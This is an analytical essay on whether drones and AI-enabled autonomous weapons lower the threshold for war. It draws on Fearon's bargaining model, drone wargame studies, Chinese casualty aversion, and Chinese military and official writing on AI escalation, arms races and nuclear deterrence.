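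In a simple example, countries A and B must divide a prize worth 100, such as the income from a disputed gas field. If they fight, A will get 60 and B will get 40 on average, but each must also pay for the war. If war costs A 20, A expects to net 40, so it will accept any peaceful offer of 40 or more. If war costs B 10, B expects to net 30, so it will give A up to 70 to avoid fighting. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 70 to war. Lowering A's cost of war shrinks this range but doesn't close it. If war costs A only 5, A will insist on at least 55, and the range becomes 55 to 70.

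Fearon asks why governments ever fight when such bargains exist. One of his two main answers is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Suppose B makes a single offer without knowing A's cost of war. B thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the cost is 20 and a 0.3 probability that it is lower.

Suppose the lower figure is 15. B can offer 45, which A will accept in either case, and keep 55. Or B can gamble by offering only 40. A then accepts with probability 0.7, leaving B with 60, or fights with probability 0.3, leaving B with 30. On average, the gamble gives B 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51. That is less than 55, so B makes the safe offer and there is no war.

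If unmanned weapons cut the lower figure to 5, B would have to offer 55 to be safe and would keep only 45. The gamble of offering 40 is still worth 51 to B, so B now takes it, and war breaks out with probability 0.3. But if B knows that A's cost is 5, it has no reason to gamble, so it offers 55 and A accepts without a war.

With the new weapons, A gets 55 on average, whether through a settlement or a war, instead of the 45 it would have got before. A lower cost of war always improves the terms that A can insist on. It leads to war here only because B isn't sure how far A's cost has fallen. A can't solve this by announcing that its cost is 5, because an A whose cost was 20 would gain by making the same announcement. It could demonstrate its weapons, but that might help B to build defences against them.

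Suppose unmanned weapons also cut A's higher possible cost of war from 20 to 10. B's risky offer is now 50, which gives B 44 on average, while the safe offer of 55 gives B 45. B therefore makes the safe offer and peace holds, even though war has become less costly for A whichever cost A has.

| What B believes about A's cost of war | Safe offer, and what B keeps | Low offer, and B's average result | Outcome |
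|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 15 | 45; keeps 55 | 40; 51 | No war |
| 20 or 5 | 55; keeps 45 | 40; 51 | War with probability 0.3 |
| 10 or 5 | 55; keeps 45 | 50; 44 | No war |
| Certainly 5 | 55; keeps 45 | 40; 30, because A refuses | No war |

In this model, the gap between A's possible costs matters more than how low they are. A new weapon probably widens that gap at first, while rivals can only guess whether it works, and narrows it once they have seen it used. If so, the years when armies are replacing soldiers with machines would be more dangerous than the years afterward.

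Fearon's other main answer is that governments can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. If B expects A to be much stronger next year, it may prefer to fight now, because it has little reason to trust A's promise not to exploit that strength. In the example, lower costs alone never give B this reason to fight. Even if war cost A nothing, B could offer 60 and keep 40, which is more than the 30 it expects from fighting. For B to have this reason, the weapons must also make A more likely to win. If A could expect 80 from a war next year at a cost of 5, it would insist on 75, and B might well fight now for 30 rather than keep 25.

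Real governments don't always behave like A and B. Leaders can misjudge how much a war would hurt their own side, and some uses of force involve no bargaining, such as a drone strike on militants with whom the attacker does not intend to make a deal. The simple version of the casualty argument fits cases without bargaining better than Fearon's does.

### Have drones led to more small attacks?

The United States carried out about 50 drone strikes against terrorism suspects between 2001 and 2008 and about 450 between 2009 and 2014, according to R&D World. The increase fits the argument that removing soldiers from danger makes war more likely, but the United States also had far more armed drones by 2014, and nobody knows how many of the strikes it would have made with piloted aircraft. Once it was bombing openly, it used mostly piloted aircraft. From August 2014 to May 2015, when its targets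 included Syria, armed drones carried out 875 of 3,800 air strikes, or 23 per cent.

The same article covers a paper by Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, who argued that the drones of the time, which were mostly slow and easy to shoot down, were unlikely to have a great impact on wars between states. About 100 countries now have military drones, and many have used them in disputes with other countries, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), an article about Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*. Comparing countries with and without drones doesn't settle whether drones cause conflict, because governments that expect trouble are the most likely to buy them.

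Lin-Greenberg argues in the book that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, chiefly in crises short of war. He calls this a "moral hazard" because leaders who think an action carries little risk may get into more confrontations. His evidence includes historical cases as well as surveys and wargames.

Drones can also make the other side quicker to shoot. In a 2018 study reported by ExecutiveGov, Postma and Zwijnenburg of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, argued that governments are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft and their rivals are more willing to shoot drones down, which lowers the threshold for force on both sides. Russia's behaviour around Ukraine in 2025 fits this argument, as Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September,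 NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire.

### What happens after a drone is shot down?

The finding that counts most directly against the casualty argument is that governments retaliate less when they lose only a machine, because they have less to avenge. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Donald Trump said that nobody had been in the drone and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

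Lin-Greenberg tested this with seven wargames, played by 28 people with American military experience. Each team acted as military planners and had half an hour to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was identical.

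All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed steps such as a diplomatic protest, sanctions or fighter escorts for future flights. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks. In the games where a crew was lost, an officer declared that "the gloves are off", and two teams chose to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

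Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, a split this clean would happen by chance only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

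Both the players and the survey respondents were American military personnel, and they were responding to a single incident with a fictional enemy. Elected leaders may be more sensitive to public anger. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to lose patience if an enemy keeps shooting down its drones, and to lose it sooner if its fleet is small. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to attack a drone when they expected no retaliation. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), which reported on his early work, raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as the Americans had.

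If these results hold more widely, drones increase the number of incidents but reduce the chance that any one of them grows into a war. If each incident were a quarter as likely to escalate, three times as many incidents would lead to fewer wars than before, but five times as many would lead to more. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether drones make war more or less likely overall, and Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim that they prevent it.

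A government that replaces crewed weapons with unmanned ones also gives up one way to prove that it cares about a dispute, which is to risk a pilot's life. When players in Lin-Greenberg's games could send a B-2 bomber or a similar unmanned one, some chose the crewed plane because it showed "skin in the game". In Fearon's terms, rivals are more likely to underestimate a government that relies on machines and offer it too little. In Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues instead that armed drones make even low-risk threats credible, because a rival without drones knows that their owner can carry out the threat without losing much. Both views could be right, since using drones may show that a government can keep attacking but not that it would accept serious losses.

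### Does the fear of casualties restrain China?

China's leaders don't face elections, so military deaths must restrain them in some other way, perhaps through families' anger, doubts about the Party's competence or the leaders' own reluctance to lose people. Most writers who think this restraint is strong point to the one-child policy, which the government enforced from 1980 until 2016.

Liu Mingfu, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, estimated that at least 70 per cent of Chinese soldiers, and 80 per cent of combat troops, came from one-child families. According to South China Morning Post's *Soldiers of the one-child era*, he told the central government in a 2012 open report that sending a family's only son into battle had been taboo since ancient times. The Washington Times (2011) had already covered his research and predicted greater social tension if many such soldiers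 died. *One Child, One Soldier* (Ryan, 2026) still puts the share of only children in the PLA at 70 to 80 per cent.

Liu's report is good evidence that someone inside the PLA saw the deaths of only sons as a political problem, but it doesn't show that the leadership would give up a war for that reason. The Pacific Forum (2025), an American research institute, goes further, arguing that the growing share of only children has raised Beijing's threshold for using force. Part of its evidence is a public lecture in San Diego that described a widespread reluctance to "send my kid to the battlefield". The lecture is little evidence of generals' views, since the reluctance it described is that of parents.

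The American strategist Edward Luttwak makes the strongest claim in *Can the PLA Fight?* (2026). He points out that a Chinese soldier in his twenties is normally the only descendant of two parents and four grandparents. Luttwak believes that countries with small families, and China especially, can't tolerate many deaths in wars of choice. As evidence that the PLA will not persist when losses are heavy, he cites its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, from which it withdrew without forcing Vietnam out of Cambodia.

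This example counts against Luttwak's theory because the one-child policy was not yet in force in 1979. If heavy losses did drive the PLA out of Vietnam, small families were not the reason. Russia is also a problem for the theory, since Russian families are small too. Luttwak's account of the aftermath of a more recent clash is better evidence.

On 15 June 2020 Chinese and Indian troops fought with clubs and steel staves in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indian soldiers died. India returned the bodies to their families at once, and the funeral of the Indian commander took place within three days. China reported no deaths until 19 February 2021, eight months later, when official media announced that four of its soldiers had died. (Indian media have claimed much higher Chinese losses.)

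The announcement came with a large publicity campaign. According to Luttwak, state media portrayed the dead as heroes and said three of them had died shielding comrades, which implied that no commander was to blame. State media also stressed that the PLA was well trained and well equipped, and that the state was looking after the families. One soldier's widow received a teaching post at the Xi'an Conservatory of Music, and another's father received free medical treatment. Luttwak infers that the Party was trying to overcome families' unwillingness to let their sons fight.

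The delay has other possible explanations. The authorities may have feared that nationalists would demand revenge, in which case they were trying to avoid escalation rather than grief. Or they may have kept quiet out of habit. The Philippines claimed that two Chinese coast guard officers died in a collision at sea in August 2025, and China refused to confirm any casualties, according to Formosa Review's *Is China Ready for War?*. But the effort the authorities put into presenting four deaths suggests they thought soldiers' deaths needed careful handling.

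Secrecy also affects how much unmanned weapons would change China's decisions. Lin-Greenberg notes that a government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. If Beijing can keep four dead soldiers quiet for eight months, a small clash already does it less political harm than it does India, and it would gain less by replacing those soldiers with machines. It could not hide the 100,000 losses in the German Marshall Fund's scenario. Fear of casualties therefore probably restrains China more in a large war than in small clashes, but small clashes are where machines could replace almost all the soldiers, and a large war is where they are least able to.

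Surveys show that the Chinese public is divided over the use of force, but they include little about casualties. Liu and Li's *Assessing public support for (non)peaceful unification with Taiwan* (2024) found that 55 per cent of respondents supported armed unification. Wong reported in the South China Morning Post that the survey covered 1,824 people and that only 1 per cent wanted war right away. Carter Center and Emory University's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026. In that survey, 38 per cent agreed that force should not be used for unification under any circumstances, and 47 per cent disagreed. Opposition to force had fallen since the previous summer. Most respondents also opposed sending the PLA to help Russia, according to Carter Center and Emory University's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese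 Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), but they may have objected to the cause rather than the likely deaths.

Experiments can better show why people support force, but *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) notes that those on autonomous weapons have focused almost entirely on Americans. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang ran two survey experiments in China for *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (2024). Information about Russia's invasion modestly raised support for using force, and information about the West's military response reduced it. Neither did much to change how costly respondents expected war to be, so something else was changing their support.

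*Modelling Chinese Youth Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands* (Davies, Edney and Wang, 2022) reports a 2014 survey that asked students at four Chinese universities about sending the navy to islands that China disputes with Japan. Students who expected China to win, or who disliked the Japanese government, were much more likely to approve. Worry about Japanese economic sanctions, the study's measure of cost, made no difference. The students were mostly women and much younger than the Chinese population as a whole, and the model did not include military deaths. But if confidence in victory matters this much, unmanned weapons could increase Chinese support for force by making China look more likely to win, even among people who don't consider the reduced risk to soldiers.

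## What do Chinese military writers and think tanks say about the risk?

The officers, engineers and scholars who worry about military AI in Chinese journals mostly fear that it will make conflicts escalate out of control. It is hard to find any who argue that governments will start more wars because fewer of their own soldiers would die. These writers mainly address other Chinese specialists, so they have less reason than a diplomat in Geneva to tailor their words to foreigners. But they write under censorship, and many work for institutions that develop the weapons.

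### Surveys of Chinese journals

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published two surveys of this writing. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading universities. On strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or start an arms race, these experts most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

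The study's key findings do not include the casualty argument, but they do include one of its premises. The experts were optimistic that AI would "lower the costs of signaling or deploying force", mainly through drones, intelligent munitions and surveillance software. They saw this as an advantage, whereas Chinese diplomats had presented a lower cost of war as a danger in 2016. Their view is reasonable for signalling, since a government that can send a drone towards a disputed reef may not need to send a warship.

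The second CSET survey is Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He told Lawfare that he wanted to test a belief he kept hearing from Americans, that China cares less than they do about the risks of AI. He searched China's main academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon". He read 130 relevant articles in full, then logged the concerns and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 were by writers who had other affiliations or gave none.

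Most of the scholars Bresnick cites believed that the new technologies could damage strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. Some also expected autonomous machines to greatly reduce the number of people on the battlefield. Bresnick does not report anyone combining these ideas to argue that fewer casualties would make war easier to start. The closest concern in his report is the scholars' fear that AI which people cannot explain, predict or control could cause "unwanted outbreaks and escalations of wars".

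This is only moderate evidence that the casualty argument is rare in China. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed technical obstacles, and an author writing about faulty sensors has no particular reason to discuss why leaders go to war. His search terms would also have missed articles that discussed ordinary drones without mentioning AI.

A third survey found much less caution. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) examines 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in their titles. Their writers overwhelmingly urged China to adopt military AI quickly, mostly for fear of falling behind the United States. Two of the few dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They feared damage to the PLA's modernisation, not war.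 The study notes that people who write about this subject tend to be enthusiasts, so its sample probably understates how many Chinese officers have doubts.

### Who says that unmanned weapons lower the threshold?

One clear statement of the idea appears in a book review from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). In *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons are transforming future war"), Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) report that "some scholars" expect drone swarms to favour the attacker and therefore to "lower the threshold for using force" (降低武力使用门槛). They were reviewing *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, an American analyst and former soldier, which both men had helped translate into Chinese. Zhu headed an institute for national security and military strategy at the university.

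In this argument, a swarm can overwhelm a defender who has too few missiles or guns to stop every drone. Attacking first then looks more likely to succeed, so each government has more reason to do it and to fear that its rival will. The argument does not depend on the attacker losing fewer soldiers, because even a government that cared nothing for its soldiers would be more willing to strike if it thought a swarm would win the war.

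Zhu and Long also give Scharre's reply that the defender may have swarms too, so the balance between attack and defence need not change. That is a reasonable answer to the argument about swarms, but it doesn't answer the casualty argument, because if both countries fight with swarms, both can expect to lose fewer soldiers.

The reviewers conclude that it is too early to say whether autonomous weapons will strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Their article shows that strategists at a PLA university knew about the threshold argument by 2019, but not that they believed it, since they were summarising an American book.

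The review gives more space to a different restraint, the guilt people usually feel to some degree when they kill, even with a missile from far away. If a machine makes the decision to kill, the people behind it may feel less responsible and hold back less. Zhu and Long call this the most worrying outcome. Their argument is about how much killing happens once people are fighting, so the loss of restraint could make wars bloodier without making them more frequent.

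Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器:国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent weapons: a new driver of international power struggles"), comes closer to saying that governments will choose war more often. Huang, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, expects intelligent weapons to widen the power gap between rich and poor countries. He thinks this will make the West more determined to expand its liberal order and to distract its citizens from crises at home, which would sharply increase the risk of new wars. His summary does not mention soldiers' lives. In his account, greater strength tempts the West to go to war, and China's peaceful rise faces new dangers.

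Searching for the casualty argument by the Chinese word for "threshold", 门槛, can turn up passages that make a different point. In a late-2025 report carried by Huanqiu, the website of *Global Times*, the television commentator Wei Dongxu said that small drones lower the "technical threshold" (技术门槛) for precision strikes, meaning that such strikes now take less money and simpler technology. More armed groups may then be able to fight, but this does not show whether any one government has become more willing to. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) calls for discussion of the "legal threshold for the use of force", which concerns when the law permits a country to defend itself.

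### Cheaper forces as an advantage

Other Chinese scholars expect unmanned weapons to help keep the peace. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), argue that AI makes individual weapons more capable and unmanned weapons cheaper. Armies can then link many of them in networks with no single centre, which makes the whole force more flexible and more likely to survive an attack. AI also speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Jia and Wang conclude that great powers will be better able to deter conventional attacks, that nuclear deterrence will be unaffected, and that the fragile balance between these powers will be easier to maintain.

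Their conclusion and the casualty argument both start from the fact that a country loses less when it fights with unmanned forces. Having thousands of cheap drones should make a country's neighbour hesitate to invade, but it could also tempt the country to attack that neighbour. Which effect is larger depends on whether the weapons are better at defending territory or taking it, and on what the country wants.

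In recent articles, PLA authors treat unmanned war as something to prepare for and win. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, expect drones and anti-drone weapons to keep improving in response to each other. They predict much faster combat, in which "discovery means destruction" (发现即摧毁) becomes normal. Hong Huajie of NUDT, quoted in Huanqiu, recommended making unmanned equipment better and cheaper, developing defences against it, and training against realistic opponents. Sun Bolin (2026), a major general and researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that AI was speeding up the development of new kinds of combat forces. Sun was born in 1936, so his views may not represent those of younger officers.

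*China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers, covered the same shift towards unmanned and intelligent combat. Its article, *China's tech advancements strengthen global peace* (Tong, 2025), appeared on 3 September 2025, the day of a large military parade in Beijing.

These authors mostly describe the benefits of unmanned weapons in terms of cost, speed and numbers. In their review, Zhu and Long treat lower casualties as a moral gain, but mainly among civilians and prisoners. They write that machines don't torture, rape or take revenge, and that more accurate weapons could kill fewer bystanders. These points, too, come from Scharre, and Zhu and Long weigh them against the danger that a machine would never spare an enemy out of pity.

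### Escalation at machine speed

Chinese writers explain in much more detail how AI could cause a war that nobody wanted. Suppose two countries have automated defences around a disputed strait. One country's system mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile and fires. The other's detects the launch and fires back, perhaps before either commander has understood what happened. Each government then sees real damage and may conclude that the other meant to start a war.

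Zhu and Long repeat Scharre's comparison with stock markets, where automated trading programs have caused sudden crashes. He called the military equivalent a "flash war" and thought it most likely in cyberspace, where programs can react to each other in microseconds. The review also mentions the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 because news of a peace agreement had not reached them. Fully autonomous weapons that have lost contact with their commanders could likewise keep fighting after peace has been agreed.

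A government could avoid some of this by requiring a person to approve every shot, but then its weapons would be slower than its enemy's. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association wrote that once hypersonic missiles and swarms are common, autonomous combat between machines "might be the only way out". If each side reasons like this, both will remove the people who could have stopped a mistake from spreading. The association also described soldiers as the ultimate decision-makers and said that ensuring they can take over at any time is a major challenge, but it did not explain how they could do so in a fight too fast for them to follow.

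In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), Bresnick reports that almost every article he read on the subject predicted that AI would make escalation harder to control. The more than 50 articles he reviewed probably overlap heavily with those in his CSET report, so the two should not count as separate surveys. Experts at NUDT wrote of greater "uncertainty and uncontrollability" in how crises break out and escalate. Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force also expected AI to make crises harder to control, and other authors feared that autonomous systems could push both sides towards "infinite escalation".

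These warnings conflict with PLA doctrine. According to Bresnick, Chinese military theory holds that Beijing can control a crisis and use it to gain an advantage, and official guidance from 2013 says that measured escalation can serve political goals. A government that believes this might send ships or aircraft dangerously close to a rival's, expecting to stop in time. If AI makes stopping harder, the policy becomes riskier for China too. The PLA writers had little to gain at home by questioning this theory, which makes their concern more credible than a warning aimed at Washington.

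Keeping people in charge of weapons can reduce the risk of a flash war, but it doesn't address the concern that the prospect of fewer casualties makes war easier to start, which applies to remotely operated drones too.

### Weapons that nobody can trust

Chinese authors also worry that the PLA's own AI will not work properly. Several cited in Bresnick's CSET report point out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades and so has little combat data for training its systems. Data from exercises is a poor substitute, because exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Even data from a real war would be hard to label correctly, since enemies deceive each other and nobody has complete information. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy added that the military still keeps some of its data on paper.

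A system trained on such data may perform well in tests and fail in war. Some writers noted how hard it is for sensors to tell military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters, as they would have to in a crisis around Taiwan. An enemy can make this worse by tampering with the training data or showing the system images designed to fool it. Testing can't rule out such failures, because nobody can test a weapon in every situation it might meet. One expert concluded that poor reliability could increase the chance of war between great powers.

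Unreliable weapons could also make leaders more careful. If a general tells the Party leadership that a new swarm might attack the wrong ships, the leadership has a good reason not to use it. Zhu and Long discuss a version of this idea called "mad robot theory" (疯狂机器理论), in which both governments may take fewer risks because neither can predict what its machines will do. In that case, better testing would prevent accidents but might make leaders more confident about using force deliberately. But Zhu and Long also point out that machines lack empathy and can't understand a leader's intentions, so they may fail to back down where people would.

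### Arms races

Militaries may field weapons they don't trust if they fear that a rival will field them first. Some of the experts Bresnick cites argue that competition could lead countries to deploy AI before testing it properly, and that a malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation".

Think tanks close to the Chinese government have asked countries to avoid such a race. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, did so in its 2018 white paper on AI security. Fu Ying appealed for cooperation at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2018. Because she was a former vice foreign minister, her words carried more weight than an ordinary scholar's.

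In a 2019 paper for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Fu argued that a lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. According to a summary by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, she also saw great uncertainty about AI's effects on military affairs. She warned that countries that did not fully understand these effects might build "a new Maginot line", after the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. A government that believes a lead in AI would be overwhelming will be afraid to slow down, even if it also accepts her warning, which helps to explain why a race is difficult to avoid.

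CISS proposed six principles for AI (well-being, security, sharing, peace, the rule of law and cooperation) but admitted that they were still vague. Four scholars, two of them from CISS, later reviewed competing proposals for governing military AI in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023). They list learning from past arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons completely and setting norms for how the technology develops, and conclude that no single approach will prevail in the short term. Researchers from NUDT joined civilian scholars at a CISS seminar on unmanned technology in September 2025 (*The 96th Security and Strategy*, CISS, 2025), so people at the PLA's universities do hear these discussions.

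Military authors tend to draw the opposite lesson from the competition. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* quotes Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, who argued that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up". Overestimating a rival can drive an arms race, and CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

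### AI and nuclear weapons

China's nuclear deterrent depends on its ability to strike back after an attack, and Chinese analysts fear that AI could help the United States weaken that ability. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes their concern that AI-assisted American surveillance could locate Chinese launch sites on land and at sea. Precise conventional or nuclear strikes could then destroy many of these sites, and AI-assisted missile defences could stop some of the remaining missiles.

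A simple calculation shows why small improvements in surveillance matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance that none survives is less than 1 in 30,000. If AI raises the attacker's chance to 99 per cent, only one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent. (This assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. In reality, one good way of hiding could save many of them.)

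This could worry the country with the launchers even if it doesn't believe an attack is coming. It may build more missiles, or prepare to fire them as soon as it detects an attack instead of waiting for the first explosions. Firing on detection leaves it only minutes to decide and makes it rely more on its warning system. The analysts Yuan cites fear that AI in such a system could make false assessments because its data is poor or biased, or because an enemy has hacked it. Since neither side can see how the other's AI reaches its conclusions, each would also find it harder to predict what the other will do in a crisis.

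Yuan goes further and claims that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis and speed up an arms race. He gives little evidence that this is a Chinese view, since his footnote reads only "Chinese sources here". A 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao in a Chinese journal of international relations is better evidence that Chinese writers fear for China's launchers. CSET's earlier survey also found a widespread fear that AI would weaken the ability to retaliate.

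Jia and Wang disagree and think nuclear deterrence will survive AI intact. That depends largely on whether AI can find almost every launcher and submarine. An attacker that expects even a few warheads to hit its cities would still have a strong reason to hold back.

Chinese authors also write about using AI in nuclear forces. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translate one article that lists three uses: analysing intelligence to recognise an attack faster and more accurately, improving command systems, and developing launchers with more autonomy. The first could make a false alarm less likely if the software works. The third could help missiles survive an attack, but it also moves people further from the weapon. The article describes what is technically possible and is not evidence that China has built such launchers.

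### How far this writing reflects policy

Bresnick stresses that the literature on escalation is not authoritative guidance for the PLA, and he saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. Most of the scholars he read wanted China to build the weapons despite their doubts, because they thought AI offered the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then in charge of the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, called military AI "a rare strategic opportunity", according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution. Because of his position, his views had more influence over the PLA's programmes than a journal article has.

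Some of the Chinese concern also comes from Western writing. Zhu and Long were reviewing an American book, and Su and Yuan describe two PLA analysts who based their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons on an article by the Western scholar James Johnson. Chinese writers may sincerely hold views they learned from foreign sources, but a repeated Western argument is weaker evidence of a separate Chinese worry than the complaints about the PLA's own data, which could not have come from foreigners.

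Censorship probably affects the casualty argument more than the others. Bresnick notes that authors who openly criticise the PLA may damage their careers, so he treated their recommendations for improvement as indirect admissions of weakness. Authors can write fairly safely that software may fail or that the United States is dangerous. A scholar like Huang can say that new weapons will tempt the West into more wars, but an officer could hardly say the same of the Party's own leaders in print, even if many of his colleagues believed it.

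## Which AI security risks do China's leaders put first?

In public, China's leaders rank threats to the Party's control at home and dependence on foreign technology as the top AI risks, far above war. In their main domestic documents, they treat military AI mostly as something the PLA should have more of. The passages on AI do not repeat their diplomats' 2016 warning that autonomous weapons make wars break out more easily.

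### What Xi told the Politburo

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, regularly hears expert lectures on subjects that Xi considers priorities. Xi led two of these study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, and gave a speech at each. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts the 2025 speech among his "precious few" direct statements on AI. The fullest public accounts of both speeches are Xinhua's reports, as DigiChina's *Forum* points out, so Xi may have said things about war that the news agency left out.

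Xi spent most of the 2018 session on economic growth. Xinhua's report, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), has one sentence on risk, in which he asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". The sentence follows a list of uses for AI in welfare, policing and public services, so he was probably thinking of domestic risks. He also said that AI was changing the structure of international politics, but did not say whether it made war more or less likely.

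By 2025 Xi Jinping's language was stronger. According to the Xinhua report in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for new laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The report does not specify what kind of emergency he meant, and it mentions neither war nor weapons.

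Xi was more specific about foreign technology. In 2018 he wanted China to have the core technologies of AI "firmly grasped in our own hands", and in 2025 he named high-end chips and basic software among them.

Chinese officials use "controllable" both for AI that people can keep in check and for technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. When Xi asked in 2025 for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software, he meant technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Readers who take every call for control as a worry about runaway AI will overestimate how much he talked about that risk. The Chinese word 安全 is also ambiguous because it means both "safety" and "security".

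### Political security comes first

The government explained its ranking of dangers in a May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. The paper lists 20 domains of national security, with politics first and AI second to last, though the order may not mean much. The government also calls political security its "primary goal", by which it means keeping the Party in power and preserving the socialist system. Officials must stop problems in other domains from turning into political threats. AI could cause such problems through a fake video of a leader, a chatbot that discusses banned subjects, or the loss of millions of jobs.

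Putting political security first gives China's leaders a reason to like unmanned weapons. If many only sons died in a war, their families' anger could become a political threat of the kind officials are supposed to prevent. Replacing soldiers with machines would reduce that danger, which would also weaken a restraint on going to war. The government does not make this connection in the white paper, but it follows from the ranking.

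The white paper does call new technology "double-edged". It says that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring unpredictable risks and could even reshape "the international security landscape", but it doesn't connect AI with war more directly than that. A separate passage on regional conflicts and the arms race blames "hegemonism" and complains about a major power that withdraws from treaties.

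They also state that China "has never initiated any war or conflict" since 1949, which is hard to reconcile with its 1979 invasion of Vietnam. A government that takes this position would find it easier to warn that AI will tempt other countries into war than to say that unmanned weapons might tempt China too.

The Chinese version of the white paper admits that others still control some of the key technologies China needs (一些关键核心技术仍受制于人), but the official English translation leaves this out. The government was apparently willing to admit the weakness to its own citizens but not to foreigners. This makes the worry about dependence more credible, since the admission does not improve China's image abroad.

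### The five-year plan and the statements of March 2026

China's legislature adopted the current five-year plan in March 2026. These plans guide budgets and regulators, so a risk named in one is more likely to lead to action than a risk mentioned only in a speech. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, found much more on safety than in the previous plan. But the only concrete AI risks it found were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan also repeatedly mentions AI's effect on jobs.

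The leadership is more enthusiastic about AI in the military part of the plan. It promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", according to EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Janes, a defence publisher, found that the plan prioritizes intelligentized warfare. The chapters on the armed forces call for stricter supervision of major projects and better military regulations, but set no requirements for testing AI weapons or keeping them under human control.

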